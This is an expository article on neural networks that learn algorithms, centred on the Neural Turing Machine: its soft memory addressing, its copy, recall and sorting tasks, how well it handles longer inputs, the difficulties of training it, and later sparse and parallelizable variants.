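# Neural networks that learn algorithms with external memory and callable sub-programs: from the Neural Turing Machine and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter onward

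## Program induction, recurrent networks and the test of longer inputs

Program induction means learning to carry out a procedure from examples of its behaviour. The procedure is usually one familiar to programmers, such as copying a list, adding two long numbers or sorting. From 2014 on, researchers tried to teach such procedures to neural networks. In neural program induction, the procedure is stored in the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can't be read as code. Two designs set the pattern for most of what followed. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network a memory that it could read from and write to. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, by Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas, had a library of sub-programs that it could call.

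In the neighbouring field of program synthesis, a system may start from the same examples, but it outputs a program in readable code, which an ordinary computer then runs. In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) built a synthesis network and an induction network for the same spreadsheet task. A user fills in a few rows (January becomes jan, February becomes feb, March becomes mar) and the system has to complete the column. The synthesis network writes a short program that takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case. The induction network reads the same examples together with the word April and outputs a, p and r, one character after another. Devlin and colleagues describe whatever program it follows as latent.

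On 205 real spreadsheet tasks, where a system scored only if it got all six remaining rows exactly right, the synthesis network solved 81% and the induction network 53%. Most of that gap arose because the synthesis system could propose a hundred candidate programs, run each on the user's own examples and discard those that failed. It did about as well as induction when limited to a single candidate. An induction network produces no program, so it can't check its answers this way. It got some rows right and others wrong on a third of the tasks, compared with fewer than a tenth for the synthesis systems. A latent program may work on one input and fail on the next because, unlike a written program, it doesn't necessarily treat every row the same way.

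Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, add that induction networks need a lot of computation, are hard to train, and must be trained afresh for every task, and that what they have learned is hard to verify. Their advantage is that nobody has to design a programming language first, which matters when the task is hard to write as a program. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) says that the two fields have competing definitions and that each claims to be the more general. The usage here is common and still current; *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) defines program induction as inferring the behaviour of an unknown program from input-output examples.

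### Recurrent networks and how they learn

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. To train the network, a programmer defines a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the network's output and the right answer. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

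All this requires the computation to be differentiable, which means that a tiny change in any weight must change the output smoothly, so that calculus can trace the effect back to the weight. Multiplication and addition meet this requirement, but fetching the contents of memory slot 7 does not, because slot addresses are whole numbers. A small nudge to the address has no effect until it selects a different slot, and then the output can jump. Much of the engineering in the later systems exists to get around this problem.

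A recurrent network handles sequences. It reads one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. In the simplest version, as *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) gives it,

h(t) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b)

where x(t) is the current input, h(t−1) is the previous hidden state, W, U and b hold the weights, and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The same weights serve at every step, so the network accepts input of any length.

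Simple recurrent networks have trouble connecting distant events. The training signal for an early step must pass back through every later step, and it tends to shrink to nothing or grow out of control along the way. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Long Short-Term Memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. Graves and colleagues summarize its central idea as x(t+1) = x(t) + g·i(t), where x is a stored value, i is new input, and g is a gate that the network learns to open or close. When the gate is closed, x can stay unchanged indefinitely. The LSTM was the standard recurrent network when this research began, and the new systems had to outperform it.

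### Copying random symbols

An LSTM can store a value for a long time, but it has difficulty storing a list of arbitrary length. Copying shows this most plainly. The network reads a string of random symbols, then a marker, and must reproduce the string with no further input. Because the symbols are random, the network has no pattern to exploit and must store every symbol.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the limit by counting. Suppose the hidden state can take |S| distinct values and the alphabet has D symbols, so there are D^L possible strings of length L. After the input ends, the output depends only on the state, so each state leads to one output string and the network can copy at most |S| strings correctly. Its error rate on random strings is therefore at least 1 − |S|/D^L. If the state holds fewer than L·log₂(D) − 1 bits, the network gets more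 than half the strings wrong, whatever its weights. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a similar bound for looking things up. If neither the state nor the work per symbol may grow with the input, a model can recall only a limited number of stored pairs, and a longer input does not raise that limit.

The bound is unconditional, but inputs are often far too short to reach it. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000. They trained an LSTM and Mamba, a newer design that also has a fixed-size state, to copy strings of up to 50 letters. Both copied perfectly within that range, but their accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A string of 60 random letters carries about 282 bits, which would fit into nine 32-bit numbers, so it seems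 very unlikely that these networks ran out of room.

The size of the hidden state is only part of the problem. The state has no separate slots, so the network has to learn a way to keep the first symbol distinct from the twentieth, and what it learns may not include a place for a twenty-first. An engineer also cannot simply enlarge the state afterwards, because the number of weights in an LSTM grows with the square of the number of hidden units, and the larger network has to be trained from scratch.

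### What recurrent networks can compute in principle

A famous theorem seems to suggest the opposite. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a control unit with finitely many states reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. It can carry out any procedure that a digital computer can. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved that a recurrent network with fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A year later, their paper *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) reduced the number to 1,058.

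The trick is to keep the whole tape inside the activations. First they cut the tape at the machine's reading position into two stacks, piles of symbols where only the top one is accessible. Then they write each stack as a single fraction q in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The stack operations become arithmetic that a network can do:

- pushing the symbol I turns q into q/4 + I/2 + 1/4
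- popping it again turns q into 4q − 2I − 1
- the top symbol is σ(4q − 2), where σ cuts off everything below 0 and above 1

An empty stack has q = 0. Pushing a 0 gives q = 1/4, and then pushing a 1 gives q = 13/16. Reading the top gives 4 × 13/16 − 2 = 1.25, which σ cuts to 1, the bit just pushed. Popping it gives 4 × 13/16 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, the value of q before the 1 was pushed.

However, every push adds two binary digits to the fraction, so the construction needs numbers of unlimited precision. With this encoding, a 32-bit number can hold at most sixteen symbols. The construction also needs unlimited time, because the network must keep computing for as long as the simulated machine does, whereas networks in practice usually take one step per input symbol. Without unlimited precision and time, the result no longer holds. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that recurrent networks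 with simple on-off units, finite precision and a fixed amount of work per symbol recognise only the regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. Such a machine cannot check whether the second half of a string repeats the first if the string can be of any length.

Even with those allowances, the theorem concerns networks whose weights a mathematician has chosen. Graves and colleagues write that recurrent networks can simulate arbitrary procedures "*if* properly wired". Training has to find that wiring from random weights, by small steps that reduce the error. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, note that nothing guarantees that such steps reach the best weights. They also compare recurrent networks with the programming language C, which can express any program but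 which nobody considers a solution to machine learning. For any finite set of examples, countless C programs reproduce them all and fail on the next case. Recurrent networks can at least be trained by following gradients, which Lipton and colleagues count as the networks' real advantage. But only a very small share of possible weights would implement the fraction-in-base-4 solution, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) considers it unlikely that gradient training would find constructions of this type.

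The gap between what a network can represent and what it learns remains. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied a family of current language-model designs with a fixed-size state. When they trained a single layer directly on recall, the best variant retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 stored pairs. Ordinary language-model training did not reliably teach such a model even to copy a passage from its own context, but extra training on copying did. They suggest the reason is that text rarely requires this kind of recall, which by their measure was needed for only about 1.7% of the words and word pieces in their sample.

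### The variable-binding dispute and two remedies

The complaint that networks lack a proper memory is older than any of these systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple units. One objection concerned variable binding, the assignment of items to roles. Suppose a network represents a belief as a set of active features. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then activates John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient, but "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same features. Adding a separate feature for every combination of person, role and deed would distinguish the two, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language.

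Fodor and Pylyshyn's second objection was about memory. A Turing machine with more tape is still the same machine, but adding units to a network changes its connections and so makes it a different network. They concluded that a network cannot have an expandable memory and so cannot have an open-ended ability such as addition, which covers sums of any length.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. Graves and colleagues discuss the dispute explicitly and place their machine in that tradition. The machine addresses the objection about memory, since adding memory locations leaves the number of trained weights unchanged. It is less clear whether it refutes the original argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had always allowed that a network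 could implement a Turing machine, and a network connected to a tape-like memory comes close to doing that.

The first remedy is to store the list in external memory. The trained network becomes a controller that determines what to read and write at each step, so it can treat the hundredth item exactly as it treated the third.

A library of sub-programs addresses a different difficulty, the length of the procedure. Adding two long numbers takes many elementary actions, but the procedure consists of one routine, "add this column and carry", called repeatedly. A controller that can call the routine by name has only a few decisions to learn at each level, and it can reuse them wherever the same situation recurs.

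### Kinds of supervision

These systems also differ in their training data. Under input-output supervision, the network is trained only on inputs and their correct final outputs, such as unsorted lists paired with their sorted versions. Anyone with a working program can generate an unlimited number of these pairs, but the network has to learn every intermediate step without being shown it. Other systems are trained on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of a procedure running on one input. For 48 + 25, a trace might be "go to the right-hand column, write 3, carry 1, move left, write 7". Traces make learning far easier, but someone must already know the procedure and write a program that records it.

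Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Program Meta-Induction*, sort the early systems by the kind of training data they use. The Neural Turing Machine and related models with stacks or random-access memory learn from input-output pairs, while the Neural Programmer-Interpreter and its direct successors need execution traces. This difference matters when comparing their results, because a system trained on traces has been shown the steps of the algorithm.

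The third possibility is to train with reward. The network tries a sequence of actions and receives a score, and training makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. This works even when the actions are not differentiable, so the network can fetch a single memory slot, such as slot 7. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018) trains a network this way to write explicit programs, and contrasts this with earlier work in which the network emitted machine instructions directly. The drawback is that a single score gives very little information about which of a hundred actions was wrong.

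### Length generalization

Since nobody can read the procedure inside a network, researchers have to judge it by its behaviour, and many different mechanisms behave alike on inputs like the training examples. A network that has learned to copy and one that has learned a method that works only for up to 20 symbols both score perfectly on strings of up to 20 symbols, and their results first differ at 21. Length generalization means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training, and Graves and colleagues treat doing so well beyond the training range as the "hallmark" of a learned program. They trained on strings of up to 20 symbols and wanted to know whether the network could then copy 100. The Neural Turing Machine kept copying well past its training range, and the LSTM did not. Ten years later, Jelassi and colleagues gave the same reason for this kind of test, writing that longer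 inputs help to show whether a model learned the copy operation or only learned to copy strings of certain sizes.

Testing on longer inputs suits these tasks unusually well. Copying, adding and sorting are defined for inputs of any length, so the right answer for a longer input is always clear, and a short program can generate as many test cases as needed.

A low score on long inputs does not always mean that a network has learned the wrong procedure. Most of these experiments count an output as correct only if every symbol is right (exact-match accuracy), which becomes harder to achieve as length increases. If a network gets each symbol right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it copies 82% of 20-symbol strings perfectly but only 37% of 100-symbol strings, using the same procedure. A network may also have the right procedure but run out of memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point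 about people, who often perform better with pencil and paper, presumably without any change in what they know. When the Neural Turing Machine copied sequences, its limit was 128 memory locations.

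## The Neural Turing Machine

The Neural Turing Machine has two parts, an ordinary neural network called the controller and an external memory. Graves and colleagues tried both an LSTM and a feedforward network as the controller. The feedforward network has no hidden state, so by itself it carries nothing over from one step to the next. The memory is a grid of numbers with N rows, and each row is one memory location that holds a vector of M numbers. In all their experiments N was 128 and M was 20.

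Read and write heads connect the controller to the memory. At each step the controller receives the next input and what the read heads fetched at the previous step. It then computes an output and a set of control values for each head. These values determine where the head points and, for a write head, what it stores there. Every operation is differentiable, so the whole machine can learn from input-output examples.

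The comparison with a Turing machine is loose. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (2023) points out that a machine with a fixed-size memory can simulate only those Turing machines that stay within a fixed amount of tape.

### Soft reads and writes

Because gradients can't pass through the choice of a single address, a soft read takes something from every location. At time t the head has a weight w(i) for each location i. No weight is negative, and together they sum to one. The head returns the weighted average of all the stored vectors:

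r = Σᵢ w(i)·M(i)

If location 7 has weight 1, the head returns exactly what location 7 holds. If location 7 has weight 0.9 and location 8 has 0.1, the head returns 0.9 times the contents of location 7 plus 0.1 times the contents of location 8. Shifting a little weight between the two changes the result smoothly, so backpropagation can compute which shift would have lowered the error.

Writing takes two steps, an erase and then an add, an idea that Graves and colleagues took from the gates of the LSTM. The controller produces an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Every location then changes as follows:

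- erase: M̃(i) = M_old(i)·[1 − w(i)·e]
- add: M_new(i) = M̃(i) + w(i)·a

The multiplication works entry by entry, so a head can replace only part of a stored vector. An entry goes to zero only if both its erase value and the location's weight are 1. Suppose two neighbouring locations both hold 0.6 in the same entry, and a head tries to replace the first location's 0.6 with 0.2, using an erase value of 1. If the first location has weight 1, its entry becomes the intended 0.2. If instead 0.1 of the weight falls on the neighbour, the neighbour's entry becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. One such error does little harm, but a head whose weights stay blurred damages neighbouring locations at every write.

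The number of heads matters more for a feedforward controller than for an LSTM. With one read head, a feedforward controller reads only one stored vector at a time and can't combine it with another. An LSTM can keep one vector in its hidden state while it reads the next.

### How a head finds its location

The weights w come out of a pipeline with four stages, and the controller supplies separate settings for each head at each step.

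The first stage is content-based addressing. The controller produces a key k, a vector of the same size as a memory location, and the machine compares it with every location. The measure of similarity K is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive number β, the key strength, controls how decisively the best match wins:

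w_c(i) = exp(β·K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β·K[k, M(j)])

Suppose five locations have similarities to the key of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. With β = 1, the second location gets a weight of only 0.34, so the read returns a blend of all five. With β = 10, its weight is 0.996.

Content-based addressing works well if the controller already has part of the content it needs to find, but it is awkward if the contents could be anything. Graves and colleagues give the example of a procedure that multiplies x by y. It has to work for any values of x and y, so it needs to find them by where they are stored. In principle, a controller could do this without location-based addressing by writing a label into each location and searching for the label. In their experiments, though, some forms of generalization depended on having location-based addressing built in.

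The second stage is a gate g between 0 and 1, which decides whether the head jumps to the content match or carries on from where it was:

w_g(i) = g·w_c(i) + (1 − g)·w_old(i)

With g = 1 the head forgets its previous position. With g = 0 it ignores the content match completely.

The third stage, the shift, is location-based addressing. The controller gives a weight to each allowed move, typically one step back, no move and one step forward. These weights s also sum to one, and the machine applies all the moves at once in those proportions:

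w_s(i) = Σⱼ w_g(j)·s(i − j)

The locations form a ring, so a step forward from the last one leads to the first.

The fourth stage sharpens the result. The controller produces a number γ of at least 1, and the machine raises every weight to that power and rescales them to sum to one:

w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σⱼ w_s(j)^γ

Together, these stages let a head find a location by its content, find a location by content and then move to the one beside it, or move step by step through memory from its last position without a lookup. The trained networks used all three methods.

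### Blurring and sharpening

The last stage, sharpening, corrects a weakness in the shift. Suppose a head points exactly at the third of five locations and should stay there, but the controller assigns weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to moving back, staying and moving forward. The table shows the head's weights through two such shifts and then after sharpening.

| | Loc. 1 | Loc. 2 | Loc. 3 | Loc. 4 | Loc. 5 |
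|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one shift | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After two shifts | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| After two shifts, then γ = 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| After two shifts, then γ = 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

After the second shift, the third location's weight is 0.66, which is 0.8 × 0.8 from its own previous weight plus 0.1 × 0.1 from each neighbour. After twenty shifts its weight falls to 0.22, barely above the 0.20 that every location would have if the weight were spread evenly. A head like this would lose its focus on one location within a single training example.

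Raising the weights to a power helps because it enlarges the ratios between them. Before sharpening, the third location has about four times the weight of each neighbour (0.66 against 0.16). Squaring the weights raises that ratio to about 17, and cubing raises it to about 70. If the controller cubes the weights after every shift, the peak never falls below 0.99, no matter how many steps follow.

However, sharpening only amplifies whichever location already has the most weight. If the controller splits its shift evenly between staying and moving forward, two locations tie, and raising their weights to any power leaves them equal. If the shift leans slightly the wrong way, sharpening concentrates the weight on the wrong location, and the next step starts from there.

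### The five tasks

Graves and colleagues compared a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller, one with an LSTM controller, and a plain three-layer LSTM. The plain LSTM was usually far larger. The table gives the range of the training inputs and the number of trained weights in two of the three models.

| Task | Training inputs | Weights, feedforward machine | Weights, plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
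| Copy | 1–20 vectors of 8 bits | 17,162 | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 1–10 vectors of 8 bits, 1–10 repeats | 16,712 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 2–6 items, each of three 6-bit vectors | 146,845 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic N-grams | 200 bits | 14,656 | 331,905 |
| Priority sort | 20 vectors with priorities | 508,305 | 384,424 |

On the copy task, the Neural Turing Machine learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error. Graves and colleagues then tested both, without further training, on strings of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120 vectors. The Neural Turing Machine copied strings of up to 50 vectors with very few mistakes, and those of 120 with a few more. The LSTM was almost perfect up to 20 vectors, but on longer strings it failed to copy even the first 20 correctly, and the part it got right became shorter as the string grew.

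Because the heads' weights are visible at every step, it is possible to watch where the machine writes and reads. During the input, the write head moved forward one location at a time. During the output, the read head visited the same locations in the same order, with nearly all its weight on one location at each step. From these traces Graves and colleagues reconstructed the procedure:

1. Move the head to a starting location.
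2. Until the end-of-input marker arrives, take in a vector, write it at the head's location, and move the head forward by one.
3. Return the head to the starting location.
4. Repeat indefinitely: read the vector at the head's location, output it, and move the head forward by one.

A programmer would write much the same procedure. It uses content-based addressing to return to the start and location-based addressing to step forward. It does not depend on the length of the string, which explains why it still works on strings longer than 20. It also never stops, but it doesn't need to on this task because the test ends when the copy should be complete.

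In the **repeat copy** task, the machine receives a string and a number, and must output the string that many times, then stop by emitting an end marker. Both the machine and the LSTM solved this perfectly within the training range, though the machine learned faster. On strings twice as long as any in training, the machine was still almost perfect, while the LSTM quickly went wrong. The traces suggest that the machine extended its copying procedure by sending the read head back to the start after each pass.

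**Associative recall.** The input is a list of items followed by one of those items as a query, and the answer is the item that came next in the list. If the list is A, B, C, D and the query is B, the answer is C. The machine came close to zero error after about 30,000 training examples, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. With a feedforward controller, the machine was almost perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training, and averaged less than one wrong bit on lists of 15.

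Its solution best illustrates why the address pipeline has several stages. After each item, the controller wrote a compressed summary of it into the next location. When the query arrived, the controller summarized it in the same way, found the matching location by content, and shifted forward by one location to the start of the following item.

**Dynamic N-grams.** This task tests prediction, and the network was not tested on longer sequences. For each sequence, a program randomly sets the probability that a one will follow each of the 32 possible runs of five bits, then uses these probabilities to generate 200 bits. The network sees one bit at a time and predicts the next. The best possible predictor counts how often each run has been followed by a one (N₁) or a zero (N₀), and estimates the probability of a one as (N₁ + ½)/(N₁ + N₀ + 1). If a run has come up three times and been followed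 by a one twice, the estimate is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The Neural Turing Machine did slightly better than the LSTM but never quite reached the optimum. Its heads returned to the same location whenever the same five bits recurred, so it was probably keeping counts there. One of its clear mistakes seems to have come from using the location for 01111 instead of the one for 01101.

In the **priority sort** task, the input is 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and the output is the 16 with the highest priorities, in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 because they wondered whether the network would discover a binary heap, a standard tree structure for sorting. Judging by the traces, it seems to have used a simpler method. The machine wrote each vector at a location that was close to a linear function of its priority, which put the vectors more or less directly into sorted positions,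 and the read head then read them in order. Both versions of the machine clearly outperformed the LSTM, but the feedforward one needed eight read and write heads for its best results. This was the only task where the feedforward machine had more weights than the LSTM.

A procedure like this depends on how many items must fit between the lowest and highest priorities, so it may not extend to longer lists as naturally as the copy procedure does. Graves and colleagues report no test on longer lists that would show whether it does.

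### Where the learned procedures failed

On the string of 120 vectors, the machine output one vector twice, so every later vector came out one place late. This is the typical risk of relative movement. Each position is the previous position plus one, so a head that fails to advance once is in the wrong place from then on, even if every later move is correct. The output fails on exact-match accuracy and also scores very badly on the number of wrong bits, although the machine made only one mistake.

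The original design does not always make this slip. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, trained it again on strings of up to 20 vectors and tested one network on 10,000 strings of each length. At 120 vectors, 36 of the 10,000 outputs had a single wrong bit and the rest were correct, so no vector was displaced. The design can therefore sometimes learn a copy procedure that is reliable at six times the training length.

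The second failure was in repeat copy. When asked for more repeats than it had seen in training, the machine still copied the string fairly accurately but lost count, emitting an end marker after every repeat beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suspect that the cause was how the number of repeats was represented, as a single value scaled to have mean zero and variance one. If the training counts run evenly from 1 to 10, then 10 repeats is encoded as roughly 1.6 and 20 as roughly 5. The controller had never received a value near 5, so its training did not determine how it should respond to one. Longer strings did not pose this problem because they consist of the same kinds of vector as short ones.

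Aleš found a similar weakness. Doubling the string length to 20 gave 78 faulty outputs in 10,000, while doubling the number of repeats to 20 gave 4,418. But doubling both gave only 104, which is hard to explain if the number of repeats is the only problem.

The third failure occurred because the memory is a ring of 128 locations. When a string needs more than that, the write head returns to where it started and overwrites the beginning. This failure is due to limited capacity, so giving the same trained network more locations should fix it.

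*Neural Stored-program Memory* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) later retested the machine on all five tasks. It trained the machine five times on each, kept the best run, and measured the average number of wrong bits on 1,000 sequences longer than those in training. The machine made no errors on copy, but averaged about 8 wrong bits on associative recall, 24 on priority sort and 405 on repeat copy. It averaged 133 on dynamic N-grams, though even a perfect predictor often guesses wrong on that task. On a version of copy with twice the original training lengths, it averaged 16. The original copy result was therefore the best case, and the procedures learned for the other tasks worked less well on longer sequences.

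Le and colleagues also combined the tasks in sequence, such as a copy followed by an associative recall. The machine had learned both tasks separately but could not learn the combination. On a copy followed by a repeat copy, the read head used the repeat-copy pattern throughout. To address this, they stored several sets of weights for each head and had the network compute a mixture of them at each step. With two sets, errors on longer associative-recall lists fell from about 8 bits to 1, but errors on repeat copy fell only from 405 to 367.

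### Heads that move exactly

If blurred positions cause some of these errors, a head that moves exactly should do better on long inputs. Several groups have tried different ways of building such a head.

Yang and Rush (2016), in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines*, point out that a soft shift generally has no inverse. On a real Turing machine, a step left undoes a step right. After a soft shift of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, no further soft shift restores the original focus, because every blend of moves spreads the weights further. Sharpening is a patch for this. In their alternative, the memories and the head are points in a plane. The controller moves the head by an exact distance, which it can later reverse, and the machine reads by giving more weight to closer memories. The system is still differentiable, because the head's coordinates can change by any small amount. It learned tasks such as copying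 and reordering more accurately than the memory designs they tested it against. They also found that adding a simplified soft tape to a memory searched by content brought little improvement on inputs up to twice the training length. That tape was much cruder than the full machine of Graves and colleagues, so this result is weak evidence about the full address pipeline.

Another option is to train without gradients. *HyperENTM* (Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi, 2017) used an evolutionary search, which mutates a population of networks and keeps the better ones, so the head could move one location left or right or jump to the best match. The networks were trained to copy up to 10 vectors and tested on 100. Of the 112 networks that solved the training task, 106 copied the longer sequences perfectly. The difficulty was finding networks that solved the training task. Every run succeeded with 1-bit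 vectors, but only 8 of 60 did with 9-bit vectors, although each run could go through up to 10,000 generations of 500 networks.

The most direct comparison comes from He and Wu (2026). *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* describes a different memory machine, whose controller moves between positions on a ring and looks up what it stored the last time it was at the same position. The positions are soft during training so that gradients can flow, become sharper as training goes on, and are exact in the tests. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the machine reversed and duplicated strings of up to 500 symbols with at least 99% accuracy. When He and Wu retrained it and left the positions soft in the tests, every run still fitted the training lengths, but at 500 symbols accuracy on the tasks that need the memory fell to between 48% and 71%, not far from chance for strings made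 of two symbols. Accuracy on a task that doesn't need the memory stayed perfect. These results show that soft positions can work well at the training lengths and still fail on longer inputs, but the numbers don't carry over directly to the Neural Turing Machine, because He and Wu's machine has no counterpart to its learned sharpening.

### Getting the machine to train

The 2014 results came without source code, and other groups had trouble reproducing them. In *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015) reported that training sometimes failed and that a large memory made failure more likely. In their associative recall experiments, the original machine rarely converged. It converged more often when they added a second block of memory that averaged the contents of the first over time.

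Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven public implementations. Some failed during training because their gradients became NaN ("not a number"), and others learned slowly. The equations leave several choices open, including the memory's initial contents. Five implementations filled the memory with random numbers, one with a small constant, and one with values learned in training.

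Collier and Beel compared the three options on copy, repeat copy and associative recall, with ten runs of each. The constant, one millionth in every entry, was fastest on all three tasks. On copy, it reached near-zero error about 3.5 times faster than learned values, while random values did not solve the task in the time allowed. On associative recall, it was 5.3 times faster than random values. So the most common choice in the public code was poor, and some of the machine's reputation for being untrainable may be due to a detail that the original paper doesn't specify.

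With the constant, their version learned copy four to five times faster than an LSTM, and it learned associative recall, which the LSTM failed to learn in the time allowed. It learned only slightly more slowly than the Neural Turing Machine's successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which adds ways to allocate memory and record the order of writes. These results measure learning speed on inputs of the same lengths as in training. They are good evidence that the machine can be trained, but they do not measure how often a successful run learns a procedure that also works on longer inputs.

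The NaN failures come from the sharpening formula. If a head's weight is spread evenly over 128 locations, each has 1/128. Raised to the power 22, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷, too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. Every weight is rounded to zero, and the rescaling step then divides zero by zero. Collier and Beel avoided this by limiting the size of the controller's outputs. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, later did the same calculation with logarithms, which removes the problem without an arbitrary limit.

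The other obstacle was the computing time and storage that training required. A soft read or write involves every location at every step, and backpropagation needs a record of the whole memory at each step. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that, for a sequence of 100 steps, the machine needed about 30 megabytes with 64 locations and 29 gigabytes with 64,000. In their alternative, each head accesses only a few locations, typically four or eight for a read, and training records only what changed. This reduced the 29 gigabytes to about 8 megabytes. With a million locations, one step forwards and backwards took 7 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the original.

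Even with its reads limited in this way, the sparse version learned copy about as fast as the original, and learned associative recall and priority sort considerably faster. Rae and colleagues then trained it on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, and it still worked on sequences of 200,000 steps.

### The parallelizable version

A remaining drawback is that the machine has to process its input in order. The controller needs the result of one read before it can compute the next, so step 50 can't begin until step 49 is finished. Modern hardware is fast mainly because it does many things at once, and a design like this leaves most of it idle.

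Faria and Candido Junior removed the dependencies that force the machine to wait, so each head's move and the vector it writes depend only on the current input. This rules out content-based addressing, which has to inspect the memory before choosing a location. They also removed the gate, since there is no longer a content match to blend in, along with the controller's hidden state and the sharpening stage. They replaced the separate erase vector with a simpler rule in which new contents overwrite old ones in proportion to the head's weight. The heads start at the first location and can only step left, step right or stay.

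Once the moves no longer depend on the memory, the machine can compute them all at the start and combine them in any grouping. For example, two successive shifts with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 equal one shift with weights 0.01, 0.16, 0.66, 0.16 and 0.01. One processor can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4, and the next round combines the results, so 1,024 steps take on the order of ten rounds. The machine can combine the changes to the memory in a similar way.

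Without sharpening, the heads would blur as in the table above, and Faria and Candido Junior accept this during training. In the tests, they set every shift weight below 0.01 to zero and rescale the rest, so a head that moves forward with weight 0.995 moves forward exactly. This only works if training has already made the shifts nearly exact, because a shift of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would pass through unchanged.

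Losing the hidden state is more serious. The original controller can use its hidden state to record that it has finished reading and is now writing its answer, or that the running total is 3. The new version has no hidden state, so it writes this information into its output and receives each output symbol back as its next input. In the experiments, a simple, parallelizable recurrent layer in front of it also helped somewhat.

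For this reason, three of the six tasks include written intermediate steps. The tasks, adapted from a benchmark that Delétang and colleagues published in 2023, are parity, movement around a ring of five positions, string reversal, string duplication, arithmetic modulo 5 and binary addition. In the parity task, the network must say after each letter whether the string so far contains an even number of a's, whereas the original task requires only one answer for the whole string. The correct output for aaabba is therefore 010001, where 1 stands for even. The ring task works in the same way, and the arithmetic task requires three symbols of working for every number in the expression. The training data include all these steps, which is more help than Graves and colleagues gave their machine and closer to training on execution traces than to pure input-output supervision. In the other three tasks,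 the output is just the reversed string, the doubled string or the sum.

Faria and Candido Junior trained each kind of network on inputs of length 1 to 40, with ten random seeds for each task, and tested it on lengths 41 to 120. They gave both memory machines 96 locations in training and 256 in the tests, which avoided the wrap-around that limited the original copy experiment. The best run of each machine reached perfect exact-match accuracy on all six tasks. No LSTM scored above 0.14 on any task. The best Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reached 0.65 on duplicating a string and less on the others.

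Those results came from the best runs. Of the 60 runs of each machine, 21 of the standard one (35%) and 33 of the parallelizable one (55%) were perfect at all the longer lengths. Most runs of the standard machine worked up to length 40 but made mistakes beyond it, even with a stable implementation and a larger memory. The mistakes were often few, since its average accuracy over all runs was 0.97. The parallelizable machine averaged 0.93, despite having more perfect runs, because it failed more abruptly. Many of its imperfect runs dropped to zero accuracy between lengths 70 and 120, while the standard machine usually declined slowly. Faria and Candido Junior suspect that the cause is the fixed threshold, which may let small errors in the shifts accumulate. The parallelizable machine is probably the better choice for a user who can test many runs and keep the best, but the choice is less obvious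 for someone who has to rely on a single run.

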